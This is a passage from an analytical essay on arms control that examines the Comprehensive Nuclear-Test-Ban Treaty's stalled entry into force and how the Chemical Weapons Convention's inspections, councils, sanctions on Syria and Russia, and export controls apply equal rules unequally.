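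If the Chemical Weapons Convention had instead required ratification by the states most suspected of having chemical weapons, including Israel, Egypt and North Korea, it would still not be in force. Israel signed in 1993 but has never ratified, and Egypt and North Korea have not signed. No state would have had a legal deadline for destroying its stockpile, and there would have been no working agency for Syria to join in 2013.

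But a numerical rule can bind the states that join early before it binds their rivals. Russia did not ratify the chemical convention until the November after it took effect. If Russia had stayed out, the United States would have been destroying its weapons under a treaty that did not bind its main rival. The test ban carries less of this danger, because a state that stops testing keeps its warheads. A member can also withdraw on the same grounds as from the NPT, and a rival's test would be an obvious ground. The British and Russian list therefore guarded against a risk that the withdrawal clause already covered.

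### The nine missing states

The treaty has 188 signatures. On 7 July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, as the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026) announced. The Pacific suffered from decades of American, British and French tests, and every state there that can ratify now has. Under Article XIV, however, only ratifications by the 44 listed states count toward the treaty's entry into force, so the region's ratifications don't count, except those of listed countries in the wider region, such as Australia.

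Of the 44 listed states, 35 have ratified the treaty. Indonesia was the most recent to ratify, in February 2012, and Russia withdrew its ratification on 3 November 2023. According to the Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), the prospect of entry into force "remains unclear".

| State | Position | What it appears to be waiting for |
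|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed 1996; Senate voted against in 1999 | 67 votes in the Senate |
| China | Signed 1996 | The United States |
| Russia | Ratified 2000, revoked 2023 | The United States |
| India | Has not signed | The United States and China |
| Pakistan | Has not signed | India |
| Egypt, Iran, Israel | Signed 1996 | Probably one another |
| North Korea | Has not signed; tested from 2006 to 2017 | Unclear |

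Much of the last column comes from Johnson, who calls the pattern "after you" politics. In Beijing in 2012, Chinese officials told her that China would be ready to ratify once American ratification was certain. They had considered going first, but feared that the United States would accept the gesture without ratifying in return and that China would lose leverage, as they thought Russia had by ratifying in 2000. In 2010 a retired Indian diplomat who had been a prominent opponent of the treaty confirmed to Johnson that India might reconsider if the United States and China ratified. These private remarks were made before relations between the three countries worsened, so they may be out of date. But they show how requiring every listed state to ratify gives each a reason to wait, since the last one can demand the most in return.

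States that are waiting for others to ratify first are ultimately waiting for the US Senate. In October 1999 the Senate voted 48 in favour and 51 against, far short of the two thirds needed for approval. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, but he used his political influence on an arms treaty with Russia and never sent the test ban back to the Senate. President Trump's first administration said it would not seek approval, and President Biden did not press for it. Since the treaty needs American ratification to take effect, 34 of the 100 senators can keep it from binding any country. American ratification would not be enough, since Egypt, Iran, Israel and North Korea would each still have to act.

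### Ways round the list

Every two years the ratifying states hold a conference on bringing the treaty into force. The CTBTO counts it a success that these conferences have always agreed on a final document, which recent NPT review conferences have failed to do. But the documents are mostly appeals to the missing states to ratify, so supporters of the treaty have looked for ways to proceed without those states.

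ORF recommends amending Article XIV, but the treaty's amendment clause applies only after the treaty enters into force. Governments got past a similar obstacle in 1994, when they adopted an agreement that rewrote the seabed-mining part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea before that convention took effect.

Carlson thinks a waiver would be simpler. The states that have ratified would declare, in a protocol or a resolution, that they no longer insist on all 44. This would impose nothing on the others, so in his view it would not be an amendment. If the ratifying states then set up the treaty's governing bodies and acted as if it were in force, "the law will follow the facts". But each ratifying state agreed to be bound only if all 44 ratified, so each would have to give up that condition, and a single objection would defeat the plan. Some parliaments might also want to vote again.

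The negotiators had considered and dropped several versions of a waiver. Australia suggested copying the 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which lets each state waive the entry conditions for itself. Other delegations replied that this worked in Latin America because members relied on the IAEA for inspection, whereas the test ban needed its own monitoring network from the start. The American version required the five nuclear powers to ratify before any state could waive the conditions. Mexico objected that this gave those powers a veto, while China complained that it discriminated against them.

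Provisional application is a more common device. Under the Vienna Convention, the negotiating states can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. The world trade agreement of 1947 operated this way for 47 years. Austria proposed provisional application for the test ban in 1995. The United States answered that a provisional treaty would lack the legal force to deal with a suspected violation, since inspectors would need the suspect's cooperation. Carlson sees more promise in applying only Article I, the ban itself. That would need no new institutions or money and could start with any willing states, though he thinks a General Assembly resolution would have to authorise it.

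Another option is a new treaty with the same text and an easier entry rule. Every state would have to ratify again, and some would be tempted to renegotiate the zero-yield limit that took two years to agree on. Carlson also warns that the test ban could split into two systems with different members.

The UN Security Council could forbid nuclear testing. A ban would bind every country at once, including India and North Korea, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. In 2016 the Council adopted a resolution that only called on states to refrain from testing, and American critics still accused President Obama of trying to bypass the Senate. A Council ban would also give India's old complaint its strongest justification, because the five states that tested most would be imposing a ban on a country that had refused their treaty.

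Carlson judged in 2019 that none of the ways of bringing the whole treaty into force was realistic, because the ratifying states were unlikely to agree unanimously. The case for a waiver is weaker now that Russia has withdrawn its ratification. In 2019 a waiver could have bound three of the nine nuclear-armed states. Now it would bind only France and Britain, which have not tested since the 1990s and show no sign of wanting to. Provisional application has the same limit. A legal commitment from those two would be worth having, but it would not cover the states whose conduct is in dispute.

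### What the delay costs

The signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996 to build the treaty's monitoring network, and 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are already in operation. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

The world has no means of settling accusations of secret testing, because there is no Executive Council that a state could ask for an inspection. In his speech marking the thirtieth anniversary, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that very small tests might go undetected, or that one state might accuse another of cheating, as the United States has done. An easier entry rule would have helped only in part. Even if the treaty had been in force since 2001, inspectors would have had no right to visit China's test site after the event of June 2020, because China has not ratified, though they might have had access to Russia's.

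The legal duty not to test is also uncertain. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose ends once it makes clear that it won't join. A state that has ratified has the same duty, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Carlson argues that 22 years was not undue, because the treaty was still achieving its purpose, and that a test explosion would plainly defeat that purpose. The five nuclear-weapon states also said in a 2016 joint statement that a test would defeat it. But the United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention. A former American official told the Senate in 2016 that this was partly because the convention's rule against defeating a treaty's purpose would reduce the Senate's power over treaties. A future administration that wanted to test could therefore argue that it was breaking a policy, not a law. It could also follow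 Russia and announce that it no longer intended to be bound.

Russia's departure was easier than it would have been if the treaty had been in force. Russia only had to revoke its ratification, which had not yet taken effect, whereas a full member would have had to give notice of withdrawal and explain its reasons.

The signatories have paid for thirty years of preparation for a treaty that nine governments can hold up without giving a reason. The preparatory commission's budget was about 132 million dollars in 2018, divided among the signatories on the UN's scale, under which the United States owes the largest share. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) reported that funding problems were threatening the monitoring work.

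## Inspecting and enforcing equal rules

The test ban's inspectors have no powers until the treaty takes effect, so most of what we know about running a treaty with equal obligations comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its agency, the OPCW, has inspected members for 29 years. Every member has the same duty to report and to let inspectors in, but most never receive a routine visit to a chemical plant, and only one has lost its voting rights for breaking the ban.

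### What members report and what inspectors check

A new member must declare its weapons, any factory that has made them since 1946, and any tear gas it keeps for its police. After that it reports every year on its civilian chemical industry. The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes the convention's three lists, or schedules, of dangerous chemicals. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 covers other toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients that industry makes in limited amounts. Schedule 3 chemicals are bulk industrial products, though armies have used some of them, such as phosgene, as weapons. Members also declare larger plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because the owners could use the same equipment to make weapons.

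Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared plants to check the figures and make sure that nobody there is secretly making Schedule 1 agents. The table gives the minimum warning for each kind of plant, as listed by India's National Authority CWC, which handles inspections in India. The 2024 counts come from OPCW (2025), and the 2025 counts from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

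| Kind of plant | Minimum warning | Inspections in 2024 | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 24 hours | 11 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | 48 hours | 42 | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | 120 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | 120 hours | 137 | 130 |
| Total | | 200 | 200 |

The 200 visits in 2025 took place in 39 of the 193 member states, roughly half of the 79 that OPCW (2022) counted as having at least one plant open to inspection. A country without a chemical industry files declarations but receives no inspectors. India received 22 visits in each of 2022 and 2023, about a tenth of a normal year's total. China, which has the largest chemical industry, reached its 500th industry inspection in 2024, according to UNODA.

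Few governments have complained about this, presumably because the burden grows with the size of a country's industry. But the convention's verification annex weakens that link by capping inspections of Schedule 3 plants and plants making unlisted organic chemicals. For the two groups combined, inspectors may make no more than three visits a year to any one country, plus one for every 20 sites it has declared, up to a total of 20. The table applies this cap to four hypothetical countries.

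| Declared sites | Most visits in a year | Largest share of sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% |
| 340 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

At the limit, a plant in the smallest of these industries is ten times as likely to be inspected as a plant in the largest. Countries with huge industries therefore have the most inspections and also the most uninspected plants. The OPCW makes up for some of this by ranking the unlisted plants in each country that inspectors have never visited by their relevance to the convention, and concentrating on the top third.

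Inspectors also visit countries that nobody suspects. In 2024 they checked old shells, mostly left from the world wars, in Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Italy. Thakur and Haru wrote in 2006 that no treaty before or since had reached so far into private business. The agency plans 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its director-general, Fernando Arias, warned in March 2026 that travel costs, worsening security and restrictions in several member states might prevent it from completing the 2026 plan.

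### The exceptions in American law

In 1984 the United States proposed inspecting any site at short notice. In 1998 Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which put the treaty into effect in the United States and made three exceptions to it.

- The president may refuse any inspection that he or she decides may threaten national security.
- No sample that inspectors take in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad.
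- Companies need not report or open up plants for mixtures that contain only low concentrations of Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemicals.

The convention gives no head of government a right to refuse an inspection. Because it bans reservations, the Senate couldn't have added such a right when it approved ratification, but Congress got much the same result through domestic law. Other members don't have to accept that law, because under the general law of treaties a state can't use its own legislation to excuse breaking an agreement.

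No president is known to have used the power to refuse inspections, and inspectors visit American plants every year. The American ban on exporting samples would matter more in a dispute. The OPCW normally sends contested samples to two laboratories it chooses from an approved list, so that neither the accuser nor the accused controls the result. If the United States were accused, only American laboratories could test the samples.

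If every member passed the same law, each government could keep inspectors out of any site it considered sensitive, including any site where it might hide weapons. Routine visits to paint and pesticide factories would continue, but inspections on suspicion would require the suspected government's permission. The American exceptions do little harm only as long as other members don't copy them.

### The inspection nobody has asked for

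Routine inspections cover only what a member has declared. Any member can also request a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote of its members if it considers the request frivolous or abusive.

The accused state gets at least 12 hours' warning before the team lands. It then has up to 108 hours before it must let the inspectors past the site's perimeter, and it can negotiate over what they see inside, for example by covering equipment unrelated to chemicals. A government therefore has about five days to remove evidence. Traces of nerve agent can last much longer than that in soil or concrete, but a few trucks can remove a small stock overnight.

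In 29 years no member has requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW trains its staff for one every year. The United States has repeatedly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention but has never asked for one. A request is risky for the accuser, which may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can say that the OPCW has cleared it, and may demand an inspection in return. The first request will also look more dramatic the longer the procedure goes unused.

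The equal right to demand an inspection is useful only if some government is willing to use it. In 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in the country's civil war, and imposed its own sanctions. Arias told the Executive Council in March 2026 that the OPCW had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more about the allegations, and that it had no authority to act on its own initiative.

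Defenders of challenge inspections say that the possibility of one deters cheating, but this claim is hard to test. A simpler explanation for the lack of requests is that negotiators designed the procedure to find secret factories, while nearly all the serious cases since 1997 have involved the use of gas or poison. An attack leaves victims, witnesses and samples in the country where it happened, so that country can invite experts to its own territory without confronting anyone's army. All the procedures that members have used rely on this kind of invitation.

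### The test ban's shared network and its inspection vote

The test ban depends much more on monitoring from a distance. Its planned network has 337 facilities in 89 countries, made up of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Most of the stations record ground vibrations. Others listen for explosions in the oceans, pick up very low-frequency sound in the air or collect radioactive particles and gases. The data go to a centre in Vienna, which analyses them and sends the raw data and its findings to every signatory that wants them.

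Sharing the test ban network's recordings with every member state does more for equality than any part of the chemical convention's routine inspections. Before the network existed, only a few governments could detect a distant nuclear test, and the rest had to rely on what those governments told them. Now Costa Rica can receive the same recordings as Russia. But countries with few seismologists still depend on the Vienna centre or friendly governments to interpret a faint signal.

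If the test ban treaty takes effect, a member state that suspects a nuclear test can request an on-site inspection covering up to 1,000 square kilometres. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. The chairman's draft of June 1996 had required a simple majority, or 26 votes. China feared that other states would use inspections to spy and wanted two thirds. China and the United States agreed on 30 in talks that August.

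Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 members of the executive council vote against it. Under the test ban, an inspection needs the votes of 30 of the 51 council members, so it is blocked if 22 vote no, abstain or are absent. Governments that want no part in a quarrel between larger states usually abstain, which lets an inspection go ahead under the chemical convention but helps to stop it under the test ban.

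The negotiators also had to decide whether a member could base its request on its own intelligence. The United States insisted that members be allowed to, since its satellites and sensors might catch what the shared network missed. China, India, Pakistan and Iran, among others, objected that only a few states have such equipment, and that those states could choose which suspicions to raise. The final text lets members use information from their own technical systems if they collected it in line with international law and with respect for sovereignty. Every member has this right, but perhaps only a dozen can make much use of it. Excluding the information would have been more equal, but it would have ruled out evidence about very small explosions, which the network is least able to detect, as the dispute over the June 2020 event in China showed.

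### Who sits on the councils

Under both treaties, member states elect an executive council by region, and no state has a permanent seat or a veto. Serious breaches can then go to the United Nations, where the five permanent members of the Security Council have a veto.

| | OPCW Executive Council | Test-ban Executive Council | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 41 | 51 (not yet formed) | 15 |
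| Permanent seats | None | None | 5 |
| Regional shares | Africa 9, Asia 9, Eastern Europe 5, Latin America and Caribbean 7, Western Europe and others 10, one alternating between Asia and Latin America | Africa 10, Eastern Europe 7, Latin America and Caribbean 9, Middle East and South Asia 7, North America and Western Europe 10, South-East Asia, Pacific and Far East 8 | Ten elected seats, shared by region |
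| Seats for states with more at stake | 16, for the largest chemical industries | At least a third of each region's seats, for nuclear capability | None beyond the permanent five |
| Votes for an important decision | 28 | 34 (30 for an inspection) | 9, with no permanent member against |

According to FAS, the test-ban negotiators chose six regions, while the OPCW has five, mainly to match the IAEA. Iran objected to Israel's listing in the Middle East and South Asia region, since a state needs its neighbours' backing to get one of the region's seats.

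The council seats set aside for large industries are a mild form of hierarchy. The convention provides that "as a rule" they go to the states with the most significant chemical industries in each region, so the United States, Germany, Japan, China and India can expect to sit on the council nearly all the time, while a small African state waits its turn. The usual defence is that these states have the most plants to open to inspectors and pay more of the budget. Any of them can still lose a vote, as Russia has four times.

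### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Other members helped it destroy the chemical weapons it declared. The UN Security Council endorsed the arrangement and promised measures against Syria if it broke the rules.

The OPCW soon doubted Syria's declaration. Since 2014 it has listed 26 problems, of which it had settled only seven by March 2026. The rest involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or that nobody has verified. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme.

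Gas attacks also continued. A joint team of the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian government forces had used chlorine and sarin, and that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas. Syria and Russia denied the government's role. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions against Syria in the Security Council, and that November Russia vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and at other sites in 2018 with Britain and France, without the council's authority. At this stage the treaty's promise of equal enforcement had failed, because Russia had protected its ally Syria and three other permanent members had punished Syria on their own.

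Russia had no veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 the conference of members voted by 82 to 24 to set up a team within the agency to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In July 2020, after the team's first report blamed the Syrian air force, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had hidden. Syria didn't comply, and in April 2021 the conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, stand for the council and hold office. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way (Naharnet, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In November 2023 the conference voted by 69 to 10, with 45 abstentions, to recommend that members stop certain chemicals and equipment from reaching Syria.

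The conference ignores abstentions when it calculates a two-thirds majority, so both decisions passed easily. If the test ban's council of 51 had voted on an inspection in the same proportions, the 2021 proportions would have given about 33 votes in favour, enough to approve it, and the 2023 proportions about 28, which is too few.

Neither penalty changed the Syrian government's behaviour, so far as anyone can tell. It changed when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad on 8 December 2024. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that in February 2025 a member of the team that identifies perpetrators entered Syria for the first time since the team's creation seven years earlier. The new authorities have since handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. The OPCW had also asked them to leave 75 suspicious cylinders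 in place at a base near Aleppo, but when inspectors arrived in January 2026, officials reported that the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard on 24 December. In May the OPCW announced that dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets had been found.

Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after completing every measure the council had demanded. In November 2025 Arias reported that Syria had not done so. Later that week the conference let the council restore the rights anyway, "taking into account any progress made", and added that the decision would set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026, with 67 states sponsoring the decision. Taha attributes the restoration to a "significant change in circumstances" (*Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons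 watchdog*, 2026).

It is reasonable to treat a new government more gently than the one that gassed its citizens, and keeping the penalty after that government had gone would have given Damascus less reason to cooperate. But the members relaxed a written condition because they liked the new government better, and a state still out of favour may remember this when it reads the wording on precedent.

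### Russia

Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using chemicals in their war. The OPCW has made three technical visits at Ukraine's request and reported each time that samples contained CS, a common tear gas that police may use but soldiers may not use in battle. Ukrainian investigators collected the samples near the front line, and two laboratories analysed them independently. According to IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025), an Indian digest, Dutch military intelligence reported in July 2025 that Russian troops were also using chloropicrin, which can kill in enclosed spaces.

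None of the three OPCW reports names Russia as the user, because Ukraine asked the experts only to identify the substance. The team that can name perpetrators has a mandate only for Syria. Arias says it is for the members to decide, case by case, whether to extend that mandate to another country. He has also pointed out that members must declare their tear gas but need not let anyone check the stocks, so the agency can't tell whether the gas goes to the police or the army.

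Russia also requested a technical visit, in July 2025, and the OPCW was still discussing "legal and technical aspects" with it the following March. Sputnik's *俄常驻禁化武组织代表：禁化武组织专家或于2027年访问俄罗斯* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency, says that Moscow has sent about 40 notes accusing Ukraine and hopes for a visit in 2027. The ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, blames the delay on people in the organisation who, he says, want to protect Ukraine's image as the innocent party. The public record doesn't show why the request has taken so long. Territory may be part of the reason, because a visit at Russia's invitation to land it has occupied would imply that the land was Russian. But Ukraine has had three visits and Russia has waited more than a year for one, so Russia has grounds for complaint, and the OPCW would do well to answer in detail.

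The accusations of poisoning are more serious because the convention was meant to outlaw lethal agents. Britain accused Russia of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Arias replied that any toxic chemical used to kill counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its source, and left the matter to the members. No member has requested a challenge inspection.

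Members have instead kept Russia off the Executive Council, where it had sat since the council began. The states of Eastern Europe usually agree among themselves who will take their seats, and when they can't, the whole conference votes (German Federal Foreign Office, *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW*). Russia came last of four candidates in 2023 (The Moscow Times, *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board*, 2023) and has lost every year since (Babel, *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*; Krychkovska, *Ukraine elected to Executive Council of Organisation for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, 2025; TASS, *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*; UNN, *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО*, 2026).

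| Election | Winners (votes) | Votes for Russia |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Lithuania, Poland, Ukraine | Fewest of four candidates |
| November 2024 | Czech Republic (128), North Macedonia (86) | 56 |
| November 2025 | Slovenia (122), Slovakia (107), Ukraine (99) | 51 |
| November 2026 | Poland, Estonia | 46 |

Russia now attends the council as an observer, so it can speak and reply to accusations but can't vote. According to *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (Telyashev, 2026), a Russian state television report, Tarabrin said after the latest defeat that states with shared military and political interests, presumably NATO members, now hold more than a third of the seats and can bend the convention to suit themselves.

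He has a point about the text, which says that one of Eastern Europe's five seats should "as a rule" go to the state with the region's most significant chemical industry. That state is almost certainly Russia. The wording allows exceptions, but after four in a row it is beginning to look as if the rule is no longer being followed. The voting arithmetic is less alarming than he suggests. Important decisions need 28 votes, so fourteen members acting together can block one, but they need at least 14 others to pass one. They also can't amend the convention through the council.

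A bloc with fourteen votes could, however, guarantee that a challenge inspection in Russia went ahead, because stopping one takes the votes of 31 of the 41 members. No member of the bloc has asked for an inspection, and Western governments can't attribute this to the voting rules.

### Are the powerful let off?

There is good evidence that the OPCW enforces equal rules unequally. It created a special team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, suspended Syria's voting rights and recommended a trade restriction. Russia has lost elections to the Executive Council, but that is not a formal penalty, and it still votes in the annual conference. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline for destroying their stockpiles without penalty. If members referred Russia to the Security Council, Russia could veto any action, as the United States or China could in a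 case against it.

Defenders of the convention reply that its members have four times refused a seat on its Executive Council to Russia, which once had the largest declared chemical arsenal in the world. States cannot do the same at the UN Security Council, where Russia has a permanent seat whatever it does. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called Russia "a systematic violator" of the convention just after Ukraine had beaten it in an election.

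But the dates weaken this reply. Russia first lost its seat in November 2023, a year before the OPCW issued its first report on samples from Ukraine. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *For the first time, Russia fails to be elected* attributed the result to both Russia's violations of the convention and its military aggression against another member. The invasion probably mattered more. If so, the vote shows that a powerful state can become unpopular enough to lose privileges, but it doesn't show that Russia faces the same consequences as Syria for the same chemical offence.

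The difference seems partly practical. Investigators had years to gather evidence on Syria, and the attacks there killed far more people than the use of tear gas in trenches. Members also have to consider what would happen if Russia left. The same worry protected the two late possessors, and it will always favour large states over small ones.

Some of the inequality is easier to remove. The conference could extend the mandate of the team that identifies perpetrators to every member by a two-thirds majority, without amending the treaty. The 2018 decision already endorses the principle. Including this power in the treaty from the start would have been easier still, because no one knew then whom it would be used against. A later extension will look like an accusation against whichever state is under suspicion at the time.

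For now, Russia accepts routine inspections. In the winter of 2025–26, inspectors visited one of its former chemical weapons factories to check that it was still being used for civilian work, and they made the same kind of visit in Iraq.

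## Trade limits and states that stay outside

The OPCW does not carry out inspections in Israel, Egypt, North Korea or South Sudan, the four countries that have not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The 193 members can make joining more attractive by keeping some benefits for themselves, or make staying out harder by refusing to trade with outsiders. If outsiders get the benefits anyway, states learn that they needn't join. Tannenwald makes this complaint about the treatment of India under the NPT. Refusing to trade, meanwhile, loses the members sales and hurts a state that never agreed to the rules.

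The Chemical Weapons Convention promises members help if they suffer a gas attack and easier trade in chemicals for peaceful uses. It also restricts what they may sell to non-members. These restrictions legally bind only members and their companies, so a state outside the convention has no new duty but has fewer suppliers.

### What members may not sell

The rules follow the convention's three lists of dangerous chemicals.

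| List | Sale to another member | Sale to a state outside |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (nerve and blister agents) | Small amounts for research, medicine or protection, with advance notice | Never |
| Schedule 2 (ingredients with limited industrial use) | Allowed, and reported each year | Not since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 (bulk industrial chemicals) | Allowed, and reported each year | Only with a certificate from the buyer's government |

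The Schedule 1 rule, set out in a legal analysis published by the WTO, has almost no effect on outsiders because these chemicals have so few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 matters more to industry. It includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The American rules reproduced in vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* ban imports of Schedule 2 chemicals from non-members, and exports to them, after 28 April 2000. That was three years after the convention took effect, which gave governments time to join before their companies lost customers.

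When a country outside the convention buys Schedule 3 chemicals, its government must certify that they are for permitted purposes and will not be passed on to another country. The American rule, in the federal code (eCFR), applies to every country outside the convention, so Israel needs the same certificate as North Korea, although one is a close American ally and the other an enemy. This treats outsiders more equally than exporters do under the NPT.

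Each new member also makes the penalty heavier for states that stay outside, because they have fewer suppliers left to buy from. Today Egypt can obtain a Schedule 2 chemical without a member breaking the convention only by making it or buying it from Israel, North Korea or South Sudan. President Bush proposed a trade ban in 1991 to create this kind of pressure. It also worked on American chemical manufacturers, who lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly because they would otherwise have lost customers in member states.

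The effect of the trade limits is hard to separate from states' other reasons for joining. When the OPCW had 180 members, its director-general, Rogelio Pfirter, named Egypt, Israel, Lebanon, North Korea and Syria as a "hard core" of refusers, according to UN News' *DPR Korea, Middle East nations urged to join UN-affiliated body*. Lebanon and Syria have since joined, Syria under the threat of American bombing. The Institute for Security Studies' *Time for Angola to Ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention* attributed Somalia's delay to its lack of a functioning government, and Somalia later became a member. Trade limits can do little to influence a state that has no chemical industry or no government able to ratify the treaty.

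### The Australia Group

The convention sets different trade limits for members and outsiders. Many exporting countries also treat some members differently from others, through a suppliers' club older than the convention.

In 1984 UN investigators found that Iraq was using mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, and that it had bought some of the ingredients legally from commercial suppliers. Several governments then restricted exports, but their rules differed and buyers often got round them. Australia brought fifteen participants together in Brussels in June 1985 to agree on common rules, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The club, the Australia Group, now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. India joined most recently, in 2018 (Australia Group, 2025).

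The group has no treaty. Its members agree on lists of chemicals, biological materials, equipment and technology, and each requires its own companies to get a licence before exporting anything on them. Each government decides for itself whether to grant the licence. Under the group's guidelines, members should also consult any member that has refused a sale before approving the same sale themselves, since otherwise the buyer could go to the next supplier.

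A country can obey the Chemical Weapons Convention in full, open its factories to inspectors and still be refused equipment that the convention doesn't mention. Members of the Australia Group face fewer restrictions when they trade with each other. The United States, for example, waives its licence requirement for many of the listed goods when the buyer is in another member country. This is exclusivity in Fehl's sense, because the lists also affect states that had no part in drawing them up.

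### The dispute over Article XI

Developing countries think the convention already forbids this. Article XI says members should carry out the convention in a way that doesn't hamper one another's economic or technological development. They have the right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of chemicals, equipment and information for permitted purposes. They may not keep restrictions among themselves, including those under other international agreements, that impede peaceful trade and are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention". They must also review their existing trade rules.

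Most of the dispute is over the words about incompatible restrictions. Exporting countries point to Article I, which forbids members ever to help anyone make chemical weapons. They argue that licensing exports is part of meeting this duty, so the licences can't be incompatible with the convention. Critics reply that the convention already uses OPCW inspections to check whether a member is honest, and that a private club shouldn't overrule the result.

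The critics can also quote the group. In August 1992, as the talks on the convention were ending, the Australian ambassador Paul O'Sullivan told the Conference on Disarmament that the group's members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for states that fully complied with the convention. The members have kept the controls. Under the promise, the exporters decided who was complying, and they have not accepted membership of the convention as proof.

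Syria's record as a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention under Assad gives states a good reason to keep licensing exports to other members. As long as challenge inspections go unused, export licensing is one of the few checks on a member that lies. Iraq also showed in the 1980s how much a weapons programme could buy on the open market.

A buyer refused an export licence has no way to answer the suspicion behind the refusal, because no international body reviews the decision. Members could reduce this grievance without giving up licensing, for instance by telling the OPCW about each refusal and letting the buyer's government offer an inspection of the plant. Exporting states would probably object that their reasons often come from secret intelligence.

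### The exchange of 2025 and 2026

Iran makes the broadest claims. In a statement published by the OPCW (2023), it said that Article XI had played a "pivotal role" in winning universal support for the convention. If so, developing countries joined partly in return for trade, and the exporters' controls deny them some of it. Iran (2022) had already called on members to remove every unilateral or multilateral restriction on peaceful chemistry, and described the sanctions against it as a violation of the convention. It has an obvious interest in that reading. It also has an unusual history with the Australia Group, which was formed because Western companies had sold Iraq the ingredients for gas that killed Iranians.

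At the annual conference of members in November 2025, Uganda spoke for China and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Their *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement* (2025) calls Article XI one of the convention's core objectives and demands the removal of "discriminatory restrictions", such as unilateral coercive measures (sanctions). It also complains that the OPCW moved considerable sums out of its programme of technical help between 2018 and 2024. Now that all declared weapons have been destroyed, these governments want promoting chemical trade to become one of the agency's main tasks. They also say that states which haven't joined "should not derive any benefit" from the convention. They therefore accept that members and non-members should be treated differently, but object to unequal treatment among members.

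China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues in a position paper on the convention that states must not set the treaty aside to create "a completely separate system". The phrase fits the Australia Group, but it could also refer to the Western coalitions that accuse particular states of using chemical weapons.

The United States' *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* answers that export controls are lawful and are not a ban. They apply to less than 1 per cent of world trade in dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and governments refuse only a small share of licence applications. The United States argues that controls increase trade overall because companies sell more readily when they trust that nobody will divert their products. Global trade in chemicals has grown enormously while the controls have been in place. Australia (2025)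 added that the group publishes its lists so that any state can use them.

The American figure is an average, but the complaint is about how refusals are distributed among buyers. Suppose exporting states receive 10,000 applications in a year and refuse 50 of them, or 0.5 per cent. If 40 of the refusals go to one country that made only 80 applications, that country loses half its orders. The published argument doesn't break refusals down by buyer, so outsiders can't tell how closely the real pattern resembles this example.

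Russia says that American sanctions stop it from paying its contributions to the OPCW. The United States replied that it had seen no reliable evidence of this, and that Russia often refuses to use the payment routes it is offered. A member that falls two years behind on its contributions can lose its vote.

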